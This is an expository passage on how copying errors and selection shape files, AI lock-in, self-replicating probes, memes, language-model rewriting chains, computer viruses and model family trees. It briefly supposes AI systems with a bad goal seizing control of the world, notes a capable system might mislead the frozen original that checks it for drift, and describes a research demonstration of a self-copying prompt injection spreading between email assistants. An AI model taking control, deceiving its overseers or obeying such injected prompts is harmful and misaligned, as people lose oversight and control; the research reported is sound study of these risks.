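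Two errors in the same block of seven bits would make the code repair the block incorrectly. But if the file is repaired after every copying, the expected number of faulty blocks in the example is only about 4 in 100 million. That is close to the protection from three copies, and the file takes up 1.75 times its original space instead of 3 times. Some longer codes double the length of a file and can restore it after any half of the encoded symbols are lost. If the positions of the wrong symbols are unknown, the same codes can repair errors in about a quarter of the symbols.

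Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that suitable codes can make the chance of a transmission error as small as anyone likes, unless the channel is too noisy for the amount of information sent through it. The chance doesn't reach zero, but it can become too small to matter in practice. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives computer memory as an everyday example. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge that constantly leaks away, so the computer has to keep restoring billions of these charges. Even so, errors that it neither detects nor corrects are very rare.

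### Could a goal last for millions of years?

A series of posts on the blog Cold Takes argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could lead to lock-in, meaning societies that stay stable for billions of years. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a later post, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the series because it was supported only by informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report.

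Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later made the case at length in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Institutions usually drift because their founders die and their successors read the founding documents differently. With AGI, an institution could store a detailed version of its founders' values, along with a digital mind able to interpret them. Error correction would protect these files from random damage, and copies in distant places would protect them from local disasters. If later members disagreed about what the founders wanted, they could restart the stored mind and ask it.

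Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could competently pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent agents would be likely to interrupt it.

This argument also applies to bad goals. If AI systems with a badly chosen goal took control of the world and copied themselves with occasional errors, their descendants would vary and compete, and over a very long time they might become quite different. If the systems corrected their copying errors, selection would have no new variants to act on and could not change the goal. Even with copying errors, evolution would be an unreliable remedy, because it favours whatever reproduces best, which may not be anything people value.

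### What error correction leaves out

The calculation for three copies assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. Suppose that each bit also has a 10^−21 chance per round of flipping in all three copies at once, perhaps because they share a hardware flaw. This is a millionth of the chance of an ordinary error, but it raises the expected number of errors after a trillion rounds from 0.000000024 to 8. Adding more copies with the same flaw would not help. The voting program can also fail. If an error made it always accept the first copy, the other two would offer no protection.

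Engineers can reduce these risks by using different kinds of hardware, writing several checkers independently and protecting the checkers' own code. They could never run enough tests to confirm a shared failure rate as low as 10^−21, so the numbers in the table cover only random noise, not the total risk. But lock-in does not require error rates that low. Eight wrong bits in 8 billion may do no harm, and an institution that notices damage can restore an older copy.

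A more serious difficulty is that copying the bits exactly does not guarantee stable behaviour. An AI system that learns may change its own weights, and exact copying then preserves those changes. Even a system with frozen weights can behave differently when its surroundings change. The Avida mutants that passed Ofria's speed test by not copying themselves had the same code in the test as in the main population, so their checksums would have matched. A checksum also can't detect a fault that was already in the original file.

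Nobody knows how to separate a neural network's goals from the rest of what it has learned, so an institution that wanted to preserve an AI system's goals would probably have to preserve the whole system. It could keep a frozen original, start every new copy from it and use it to judge whether working systems have drifted. What a copy learned would not pass to later copies, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model, so selection could not accumulate the changes. But the institution would lose much of what its systems had learned. The frozen original would also have to judge situations that nobody had tested it in, and a more capable system might be able to mislead it. The biggest gap in the case for lock-in is that error correction keeps the original unchanged but cannot make its judgments correct.

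Selection can also act on parts of a system. Cancer cells multiply inside a body even though they eventually kill it, and pieces of code could spread in a similar way inside a large network of AI systems. Designers could add something like an immune system. Animals have immune systems because they helped their ancestors reproduce, but selection would work against a defence that protected people at the expense of an AI system's own growth. The defence could still last if the system copied it exactly, because selection can't remove it until a variant without it appears.

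Exact copiers might also lose to rivals that adapt. In Avida, error-free programs beat error-prone ones in the short run, but over longer periods a lineage that never changed would fall behind. An institution could avoid this by keeping its goal fixed and redesigning everything else, as long as the goal itself does not hold it back. Bacteria similarly keep their core genes stable while their contingency loci vary. An institution could also test new designs before adopting them, whereas random mutations are not tested in advance.

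Perfect copying does not prevent selection among competing institutions whose goals already differ. Suppose that two institutions start at the same size and copy their goals perfectly, but one goal requires less spending on things other than growth, so the institution with that goal grows 1% faster per generation. After 1,000 generations, it is about 21,000 times as large as the other. This kind of selection can favor only goals that are present at the start. A single institution without rivals would not face it, nor would several institutions that agreed to divide the available resources and could enforce the agreement.

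### Self-copying space probes

Many of these questions came up decades earlier in a debate about spacecraft. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, mines raw materials there and builds copies of itself, which fly on to more stars. Wiley cites estimates that such probes would need between 4 million and 300 million years to fill the galaxy, a short time compared with its age of more than 10 billion years. Their apparent absence from the solar system is therefore a difficult version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations.

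In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman explained the absence of such probes by arguing that a cautious civilization would never build them, because a mutation could lead the probes to destroy their makers' home world or to multiply until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

The physicist Frank Tipler, whose earlier paper Sagan and Newman were answering, had already accepted that mutation was a danger. He replied that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so basic that a mutant could not work. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A parent probe would compare the checksum of each new probe's program with the correct one and launch the new probe only if they matched.

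Wiley also compares the danger to cancer. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. Many people never develop a malignant tumour, so Wiley expects the risk from a galaxy of probes to be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even without better engineering. The comparison is loose because it assumes that copying a probe is as safe as dividing a cell, and we can't infer from cells how often a probe's copying would go wrong. Neighbouring cells can also help to contain a tumour, but probes would be light years apart. The checksum is a better argument because it addresses the copying process directly.

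Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand (2005) raised a different possibility, that some mutants would prey on other probes and slow the exploration. Wiley replies that the predators would struggle to catch the explorers, because the explorers move outward at full speed while the predators start later, from one place, and have to stop to reproduce. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) makes a similar point about speed. Predators could still catch explorers that had run out of new stars, but by then the explorers would have reached most of the galaxy.

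### When the blueprint is exact but the factory is not

Error correction protects a probe's program, but the probe must also build a physical body. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that probes could deteriorate even if no bit changes in their computers. Machines cut, weld and assemble parts with limited precision, and a slightly faulty factory builds a slightly worse one. Living cells face the same problem because ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, are partly made of proteins. Models of cells show that errors settle at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses.

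Kowald's argument adds an important exception to von Neumann's rule that offspring do not inherit bodily damage. A fault in the builder can affect everything it builds, including the next builder.

Kowald illustrates the decline with a simple model. The functional state of a probe, S, starts at 1 and falls by 5% in each generation. The number of years needed to build the next probe, T, rises as S approaches 0.1, at which point replication stops:

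**S(n) = 0.95^n and T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)**

| Generation (n) | Functional state | Years to build the next probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 850 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1,640 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 3,710 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 14,900 |
| 44 | 0.105 | 91,000 |

If stars are 5 light years apart and each journey takes 500 years, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never reach 225 light years. Without the decline, they would reach it in 45,000 years.

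This differs from Eigen's error threshold, where some copies are exact and selection can favour them. Here every probe is worse than its parent, so selection has no exact copies to favour. The 5% loss is an assumption, and Kowald presents the model only as an illustration. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it in 5-light-year steps would take about 20,000 generations. In this model, the probes could get that far only if each generation lost no more than about 0.01% of its function.

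Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the decline, since cells do, but he argues that they would have no reason to. Inspecting parts and rejecting bad ones takes time and extra machinery. Designers who live for at most a few thousand years would prefer fast results from nearby stars, so they would choose a quicker, less accurate probe that eventually fails.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that several layers of error detection and correction, combined with a limit on the number of generations, would prevent mutation and remove the error catastrophe. This is convincing for the program, but to copy its hardware accurately the probe would also have to measure its parts against a standard that did not itself deteriorate, which is a manufacturing problem rather than a coding one.

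To explain the Fermi paradox, Kowald's argument also has to hold for every civilization, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. Digital minds that could last for millions of years, or institutions locked into a very long-term goal, would have good reason to be that exception.

The hardware could fail for other reasons. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether a probe could make every material it needs, including electrical insulation and packaging for computer chips, without supplies from home. Its parts might also have to survive journeys of more than 10,000 years. If those problems can't be solved, a perfectly preserved blueprint would be of little use.

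### What competition would select for

If the engineering problems are solvable, many groups of colonists with different aims could spread outward from one place. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks which aims would then be common at the frontier after a long time. He assumes that colonies act independently, that their values vary or can change, and that whoever reaches an unoccupied star first keeps it.

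A colony at the frontier has to decide how long to grow before it launches ships. Suppose it waits until it can launch 100, and one ship in 50 founds a new colony, so it has two successors on average. A colony that launched after building only 60 ships would still average 1.2 successors, and they would arrive sooner. Its descendants would pull ahead, and colonies that launched even earlier could later overtake them. The process stops when frontier colonies average just one successor each, because any group that launched sooner would die out. The frontier then moves at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted.

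Sturdier ships are extremely valuable under these conditions. If only one ship in a trillion survives a journey, a ship that can pass through twice as much hazardous space has a one in a million chance, because its chance of surviving is the square root of the ordinary ship's. A million of these ships would be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists would use resources that support rapid growth and ignore those that take longer to develop. Any who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. Such a wave could have passed the solar system and left it untouched, with plenty of unused starlight around it. Hanson acknowledges that his analysis largely leaves out slower waves of colonists with different values, who might use what the first wave left behind.

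In this model, varied aims among the first colonists could be enough for selection, even without copying errors. If all the colonists started with the same goal and copied it exactly, selection could not change what they valued. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Colonies with very different aims could also avoid the race if they agreed on how to divide the stars and could enforce the agreement.

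Even without an agreement, colonists who care about more than expansion might not fall far behind. In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Locusts' advantage could be small, because the Eudaimonians could expand first and create good lives later. If both send equally fast ships and differ only in what they do with a star once the frontier has moved on, selection at the frontier favours neither. The Eudaimonians would lose ground only if their values slowed their expansion at the frontier or they could not defend the stars they had settled.

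The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related concern about digital minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their work to specialized programs because these are more efficient, until no conscious minds are left. In another, minds remain conscious, but those that spend time on play, art or friendship lose out to those that only work. Human evolution may have favoured art and humour partly because they displayed their makers' abilities, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would remain useful for this. An economy of digital minds might have more efficient ways to check what a worker can do.

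Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. This would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making body that can prevent threats to its own authority. The singleton would have to last, because competition could resume if it failed. Exact copying would help it preserve its rules, including bad ones. It could reduce that danger by locking in only the limits on competition and leaving its other aims open to revision.

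## Ideas and texts that change as they are copied

People copy ideas much less accurately than computers copy files. A story or a recipe can change every time someone passes it on, yet some traditions last for centuries. They might last because people keep choosing the better versions, or because people who forget or misunderstand something tend to rebuild it in the same way.

### Memes and the accuracy problem

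Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He explains in *The Selfish Meme* (TIME, 1999) that he wanted to show natural selection does not depend on DNA.

One of his examples is a Chinese junk that he learned to fold from paper when he was about nine. He taught his friends at boarding school, and the skill spread like measles. His father had learned it at the same school 25 years earlier, in an almost identical craze that the matron had started.

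Most ideas may change too much for selection to improve them. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, express this objection, which they attribute to the anthropologists Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, with two rival ideas, A and B. Suppose that each learner copies one person and mistakes either idea for the other with probability u. The share of people who hold A then changes from q to:

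**q′ = (1 − 2u)q + u**

For genes, u is about one in a million, so A's share, q, hardly changes in a generation. If u is 0.2, q falls from 80% to 68% in one generation and to 52% after five. At that rate, only very strong selection could keep the better idea common.

Blackmore (2024) argues in *Gene and Meme* that accuracy depends on what people copy. Copying the instructions for making something works better than copying the finished product, because accidents to the product do not affect later copies. If each child copied the shape of the previous child's paper boat, a crooked sail would reappear in every later boat, along with any new mistakes. A child who learns the folds can ignore a crooked crease and fold the next sheet properly. Von Neumann's machine has the same protection because it also copies instructions.

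Blackmore accepts that people still pass on many memes, such as gestures, by imitating what they see or hear. She sees this as a sign that memes are young replicators, since genes have had about four billion years to develop accurate copying. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) objects that the word "replicator" hides von Neumann's distinction between code that a system interprets and a description that it copies. A child who watches someone fold a paper boat has no separate description to copy, so they have to work out the instructions from the movements.

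### Rebuilding ideas instead of copying them

A child who ignores a crooked crease is using what he already knows about folding paper to correct what he saw. In *An Epidemology of Representations*, Sperber denies that communication copies ideas from one mind to another like a photocopier. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that a chain of very similar copies, each of which helped cause the next, is not enough to show memetic inheritance, because the copies might be similar only because every learner rebuilt the idea in the same way. The stability of a tradition does not prove that copying is accurate either, because that stability is what needs explaining.

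His alternative is that errors tend towards certain versions, which he calls attractors. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, illustrate this with Cinderella. Nobody repeats the story word for word, but storytellers keep including the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these are easy to remember. Details can therefore vary between tellings without the story drifting steadily from its usual form. Attractors can come from people's surroundings as well as their minds.

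Models of iterated learning, in which each person learns from what the previous person produced, express this idea mathematically. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed that, under certain assumptions, a chain of learners converges on whatever the learners expected before they saw any examples.

Take two rules for forming plurals. Someone who follows rule A uses a regular ending 90% of the time, and someone who follows rule B uses it 10% of the time. Before hearing anything, every learner thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the right rule. The learner hears one plural from the previous person and updates this estimate, to 95% after a regular ending or 21% after an irregular one. The learner then adopts a rule at random with these probabilities and produces one plural for the next learner:

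| Learners so far | Chance of rule A if the chain starts with A | Chance of rule A if it starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 5 | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

After ten learners, the starting rule makes almost no difference, and the chance of A matches the learners' original expectation. This happens without anyone selecting the better rule. Hearing more examples would slow this convergence but not change the result. The result does depend on how learners choose a rule. If every learner adopted the likelier one, A and B would end up equally common in this example, despite the expectation in favour of A.

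*Searching for Structure* (2024) applies iterated learning to language models, programs that learn from text how to write more of it. The models learned made-up words for groups of objects that differed in shape, colour and number, and later generations learned part of the previous generation's language. In one of the resulting languages, the words for two objects end in "pepi" and most words for three end in "pitite". The word "ginupepi" covers two orange, two blue or two green objects of the same shape. Sharing a word in this way makes the language easier to learn, but the language can no longer express every difference.

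### How selection can work with inaccurate learners

Henrich and Boyd accept, for the sake of argument, that people copy badly and that attractors shape what they learn. They use three models to show that selection could still improve culture. They and Peter Richerson later defended the same position in a 2008 paper.

One model addresses the objection that ideas are not separate units like genes. It places people's beliefs about the Moon on a scale from 0, a conscious being, to 1, a lump of rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but harder to hold, so learners move towards one of the two ends, which are called attractors. In a simulation of 200 people, each learner moved half of the remaining distance, and learners were only 5% more likely to copy people at 1 than people at 0. Almost everyone was soon near one end, and the small advantage in being copied then determined which belief spread, as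 it would with two genes. Strong attractors had therefore created the separate units that ideas were supposed to lack. This requires at least two attractors, because with only one there would soon be no differences left to select between.

In another model, a group can preserve an idea even though individuals copy it badly. Each learner observes ten people, guesses which idea each one holds and adopts the idea that seems more common. The chance of misjudging any one person is still 0.2. If everyone holds A, only about 2% of learners end up with B, compared with 20% when each learner copies one person. If 80% hold A, its share rises to 87% in the next generation, whereas it would fall to 68% if each learner copied one person.

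This works like the majority vote that protects three copies of a file, and it also depends on errors being independent. Suppose instead that B is an attractor, so that learners mistake A for B 60% of the time and never make the opposite mistake. If everyone starts with A, 40% of learners who copy one person will acquire it, but only about 27% of those who follow the apparent majority will. So conformity answers the objection that copying is noisy, but not the objection that errors lean in one direction.

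Conformity also makes it harder for a rare improvement to spread. Henrich and Boyd therefore added to their model a tendency to learn from successful people. When holders of A were twice as successful as holders of B, A spread even though individual learners made many mistakes.

The third model has no exact copies at all. N people try to learn a skill from the best performer among them. A typical attempt falls short of the original by α, while β measures how widely attempts vary. The average level of skill, z̄, then changes by:

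**Δz̄ = β(0.577 + ln N) − α**

Skill improves if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). That means at least 84 learners when α is five times β, and 227 when it is six times β. More varied mistakes (a larger β) help because a few learners accidentally do better than their teacher, and the next generation can learn from them. Henrich used this model to explain why Tasmania lost technologies over the last 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in the number of people who could learn from each other. The model makes improvement look easier than it often is, because it assumes that everyone can recognize the best performer and learn from that person.

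### What the Price equation separates

Henrich and Boyd agree with Sperber that culture changes, but they emphasize the selection term of the Price equation, which depends on whom people learn from. Sperber emphasizes the transmission term, which measures the average difference between learners' versions and the versions they learned.

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) shows that the effects of selection and of changes made during learning can be hard to tell apart. He simulated 1,000 singers for 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, so selection made songs simpler. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, singers with complex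 songs attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed selection. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs of the decline in complexity looked almost identical.

Researchers therefore cannot infer selection just because a culture becomes better suited to its users. They also need to know who learned from whom and how each version changed. Nettle expects the transmission term to matter much more for culture than for genes, because people usually copy culture for a purpose and change it to suit that purpose, whereas DNA copying does not depend on what a gene does.

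Acerbi and Mesoudi think the two camps differ mainly in focus. Parents naming a baby usually choose an existing name without altering it, but people who retell Cinderella rebuild much of the story, so the balance between selection and rebuilding can differ from one part of culture to another. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber treat selection as a special case of attraction, while Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, combines the two in hybrid explanations.

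The difference still affects predictions. Selection needs variation, so it could not simplify a complex song that everyone sang the same way. Forgetful learners could still simplify it, because their errors would create simpler versions even if nobody preferred them.

### Text memes on Facebook

Researchers can rarely trace who copied an idea from whom, but Facebook made this possible for some texts. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) studied 4,087 text memes in more than 460 million posts from April 2009 to October 2011. Facebook didn't yet have a "share" button for these posts, so people copied and pasted a friend's text or retyped it, and some changed it.

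The researchers matched each post to the most similar earlier post by a friend of the person posting. They counted a post as a mutation if its text differed from everything that person's friends had posted. One popular text said that no one should die because they could not afford health care, and asked readers to post it as their status for the rest of the day. About 89% of its copies were exact, and 11% contained a change. Business Insider's *Facebook Discovered How Stuff Goes Viral By Analyzing Thousands Of Your Posts* reports 121,605 variants in 1.14 million posts, which is consistent with that mutation rate. More than 470,000 posts used the most popular wording.

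Most changes seem to have had little effect on how often people copied a text. Adamic and colleagues compared the data with a Yule process, in which every existing post is equally likely to be copied next and each new copy has the same chance of mutating. No variant has an advantage in this model, but older variants tend to become more common because they have had more time to spread. When mutation is rare, half of the variants should have a single copy and about 1 in 100 should have at least 100. The model fitted most memes well, so selection isn't needed to explain why a few variants became much more common than the rest.

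Some phrases did go with more copies, however. For each phrase, the researchers compared variants of the same meme with and without it:

| Phrase in the text | Average number of copies, compared with variants without it |
|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 times |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 times |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 times |
| "if you love your" | 2.00 times |
| "ago comment like unlike write" | About 0.25 times |

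The last phrase came from Facebook's own buttons, which people had accidentally copied along with the text. In several of the successful phrases, the writer asks readers to copy the text or makes it easy for them to agree. Another common formula is the claim that most readers won't copy the text but a few with some admirable quality will. Variants with this formula averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. In 102 of the 144 memes where it appeared, the person who introduced it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had. Useful phrases could therefore move between texts, much as bacteria pass genes to one another.

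These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the researchers didn't add phrases at random. Some variants may have had more copies because they were older or their authors had more friends. But each phrase in the table's first four rows appeared in at least 20 memes, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The health-care text also changed as it reached different groups. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted versions about health care averaged −0.87, those who posted versions about beer averaged 0.22, and those who posted complaints about government taxes and spending averaged 0.97. The people who wrote these versions often changed the message on purpose, so the mutations were not random, unlike most of those in Tierra or Avida.

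Adamic and colleagues studied one kind of text on one website. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that people have little reason to copy and paste once they can press a "share" button. The button makes exact copies, so accidental mutations disappear and new variants appear only when someone edits or rewrites the text. But even direct quotations can change when people copy them by other means. In *Memes Online*, Simmons, Adamic and Adar found that quoted text changed frequently, and that the likelihood of a change depended partly on the authority of the source and the type of website that copied it.

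### Chains of language models

Language models now rewrite texts that other models may later read and rewrite again. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of repeated rewriting in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a new copy of the model and continued for 50 steps. The models' weights stayed the same, unlike in experiments where models train on other models' output and lose rare information.

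The main experiment used six models, 20 initial texts and three tasks: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. With five chains for each combination, this made 1,800 chains. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at every step. To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial score:

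**final score = I + s × initial score**

Here I is a constant and s measures how much of the initial difference between texts remains after one chain. If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains settle at I/(1 − s), the position of the attractor, and the researchers defined its strength as 1 − s. Suppose I is 8 and s is 0.5 for difficulty, which roughly measures the years of schooling a reader needs. A text that starts at 10 reaches 13 after one chain and 14.5 after two. Further chains bring it closer to the attractor at 16.

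Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so the starting text mattered less when models had more freedom. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero and had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Chains of GPT-3.5 or Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while chains of GPT-4o-mini or Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This is not very surprising, because any process that gradually loses information about the initial text will tend to give a value of s below 1. The attractors' positions are more informative because they show where each model takes the text. The researchers also estimated these positions from the first 10 steps and found by visual inspection that the estimates matched the results after 50 steps reasonably well.

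One pass through a model could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may have different attractors. But testing a model once would still not reveal a small bias that builds up over many steps.

An earlier study by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) found that chains of language models favour some of the same content as people, including negative, social and threat-related information. Perez and colleagues also cite work in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information. Texts may therefore change differently when they pass between models than when they pass between people.

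The chains that Perez and colleagues built could not show some texts spreading better than others, because every text had exactly one successor. Because all the texts had equal fitness, the selection term of the Price equation was zero and all the change came from transmission. To find out whether some texts spread because models reproduce them, researchers would have to count how many copies different variants leave, as Adamic and colleagues did for texts copied by people.

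Someone can design a text that gets an AI model to copy it. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in test email systems with a prompt that made an AI assistant include the prompt in its replies, where other assistants could read it and do the same. This prompt relied on a model to follow its copying instructions, whereas the Facebook texts relied on human readers. The deliberate attack in a test system is evidence that such copying is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it happens elsewhere or whether the prompts would improve through selection.

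## Programs and AI models that people copy, change and choose

Computers copy software exactly, so copying errors almost never improve it. New versions appear because somebody edits the code, and they spread because people choose them or because the program copies itself. The division of this work differs between viruses, contest entries, AI models and automated breeding, in which AI systems propose the changes:

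| | What copies inherit | Who changes it | What decides which versions spread | Do improvements accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses and worms | Program code | Mostly their authors | Antivirus software and the machines they reach | Yes, when authors reuse earlier code |
| Contest entries | Program code | Contestants | A public score | Yes, within days |
| Shared AI models | Weights | Developers, by further training | Developers' choice of which model to build on | Not yet clear |
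| Automated breeding | The code around a fixed AI model | The AI systems themselves | A test score | Yes, over 80 rounds in one experiment |

### Viruses and worms

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs. A worm is a separate program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Both resemble digital organisms running outside a closed environment, but Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, argued that viruses do not evolve by themselves. Some had more than a dozen variants, with differences ranging from two or three instructions to major changes in what they did. Programmers appeared to have created these variants to avoid detection or cause a different kind of damage. Some viruses alter the appearance of their own copies, but a programmer designed how they do this, and the copies still do the same thing.

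Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) reached a similar conclusion about later viruses in *Darwin Inside the Machines*. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of them. Ordinary machine code also breaks easily. In systems such as Avida, from several to tens of per cent of mutations leave a working program, but the code on most personal computers tolerates changes in only a fraction of a per cent of its length. Ray had designed Tierra's language to avoid this fragility.

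Accidental damage has occasionally produced new variants of computer viruses. In one case, random damage changed a part of a virus that it did not need for copying, and most antivirus scanners no longer recognized it. A fault in Microsoft Word corrupted viruses in documents and created thousands of variants, many of which still worked.

The virus that scanners missed meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, because it differed from its relatives, passed the difference on and was harder to remove. But this was a single step, and a new ability would usually take several. Programs are copied exactly and their code breaks easily, so useful copying errors are very rare. Spafford thought that a virus able to evolve would probably have to be larger than the operating system it ran on. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought the idea was simpler than that, but their argument was theoretical and they knew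 of no working example. Their evidence dates from the 2000s, so it does not show whether one has appeared since.

Computer viruses have ancestries because their authors reuse code. *Constructing computer virus phylogenies* (Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 1998) points out that a virus often contains fragments of several earlier ones, so its ancestry can be a network instead of a simple tree.

Gupta, Kuppili and colleagues (2007), in *Characterizing Malcode Evolution*, tried to reconstruct these relationships on a large scale. The antivirus company McAfee had records of 44,504 malicious programs from 1987 to 2006, 8,182 of them with detailed descriptions. The researchers picked out about 5,300 recurring phrases from these descriptions. They generally linked a newer program to an older one if more than 70% of the newer program's phrases also appeared in the older one's description. If two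 possible parents shared nearly the same features with a program, they kept only the closer one.

This produced 702 families with about 3,500 members in total. The other 4,681 programs did not fit into any family. Half of the families had two members and more than 90% had fewer than ten, but the largest had 118. The 25 largest families spanned seven generations on average.

Gupta and colleagues compared descriptions instead of code, so some programs they counted as related may have been written independently to attack the same weakness. As a check, they compared their trees with the family names that McAfee's experts had given. If a program's family name was known, finding its tree would take about one yes-or-no question on average, compared with more than nine if the programs had been sorted at random. The trees also reproduced some known histories, such as that of the worm Mytob, which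 combined features of two earlier programs. Malicious software therefore does accumulate what its writers would consider improvements, but people carry them from one program to the next.

### Contests where everyone could copy the leader

Virus authors hide their work, so researchers have to guess who copied whom. The software company MathWorks ran programming contests that left a much better record. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analyses 19 of these contests, held between 1998 and 2012, which attracted 47,967 entries.

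In each contest, an average of 120 people spent a week on a problem that was too hard to solve exactly, so entrants could keep finding better approximations. The organizers scored entries mainly on how well they did the task and how fast they ran. They then published each entry's code and score, and anyone could copy the code, change it and submit the result. In later contests, entrants could not see each other's code for the first two days, but the researchers left those days out of their main analysis.

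On average, the best solution in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. Only about 6% of entries took the lead. Contestants copied heavily. Half of all entries shared more than 90% of their lines of code with the current leader, and only 3.8% of entries had at least half new lines.

Most entries were either small changes to the leader, which Miu and colleagues call tweaks, or very different programs, which they call leaps:

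| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio among all entries | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Ratio among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
| Average improvement when they took the lead (on a common scale) | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |

A tweak was about five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead, but a successful leap gained 11 times as much as a successful tweak. If these averages are representative, leaps accounted for about 6% of new leaders and 40% of all progress, and the average leap, including failures, gained between 1.4 and 2 times as much as the average tweak. But a leap takes longer to write, so contestants wouldn't necessarily have done better by trying more of them. The averages are also rough because the gains varied so much.

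Although 94% of entries failed to beat the leader, they did little harm because the next contestant could still start from an exact copy of the leader's code. This protected the contests from the loss of skills in Henrich's model. Muller's ratchet cannot operate under these conditions either, because chance cannot remove the best version.

Copying also combined the work of many people. A typical entry took its lines from about three recent entries, but those lines had first appeared in an average of 49 entries. Successful entries contained code from an average of 19 contestants. Contestants could take improvements from any lineage, unlike self-copying programs without recombination, which can inherit them only from their own ancestors.

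The disadvantage was that entries became more alike. Contestants had good reason to build on the leading entry, since so much work had already gone into it, but a different approach that might eventually have beaten it could disappear before anyone improved it. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same contests, found that most of the progress came from people who switched flexibly between copying and innovation. People who nearly always did one or the other contributed less.

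### Family trees of AI models

Developers copy and alter AI models in a similar way, but they mostly change the weights instead of the code. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means making an exact copy of a model's weights and training the copy further on new examples. The new model inherits what its parent learned, and any model later fine-tuned from the new one inherits what both learned. Shvartzman and Ram's networks, by contrast, did not inherit weights.

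Three other methods produce offspring. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. An adapter adds a small set of new weights to the old ones. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the offspring has more than one parent. In all four methods people or their tools do the copying, so a model can leave many descendants without being able to copy itself.

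Hugging Face is the largest public website for sharing such models. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on all 1.86 million models there. Each model has a set of labels, which can include its licence, languages, task and the model it came from. The researchers used this last label to build family trees of models, so the trees miss any relationship that a developer did not record.

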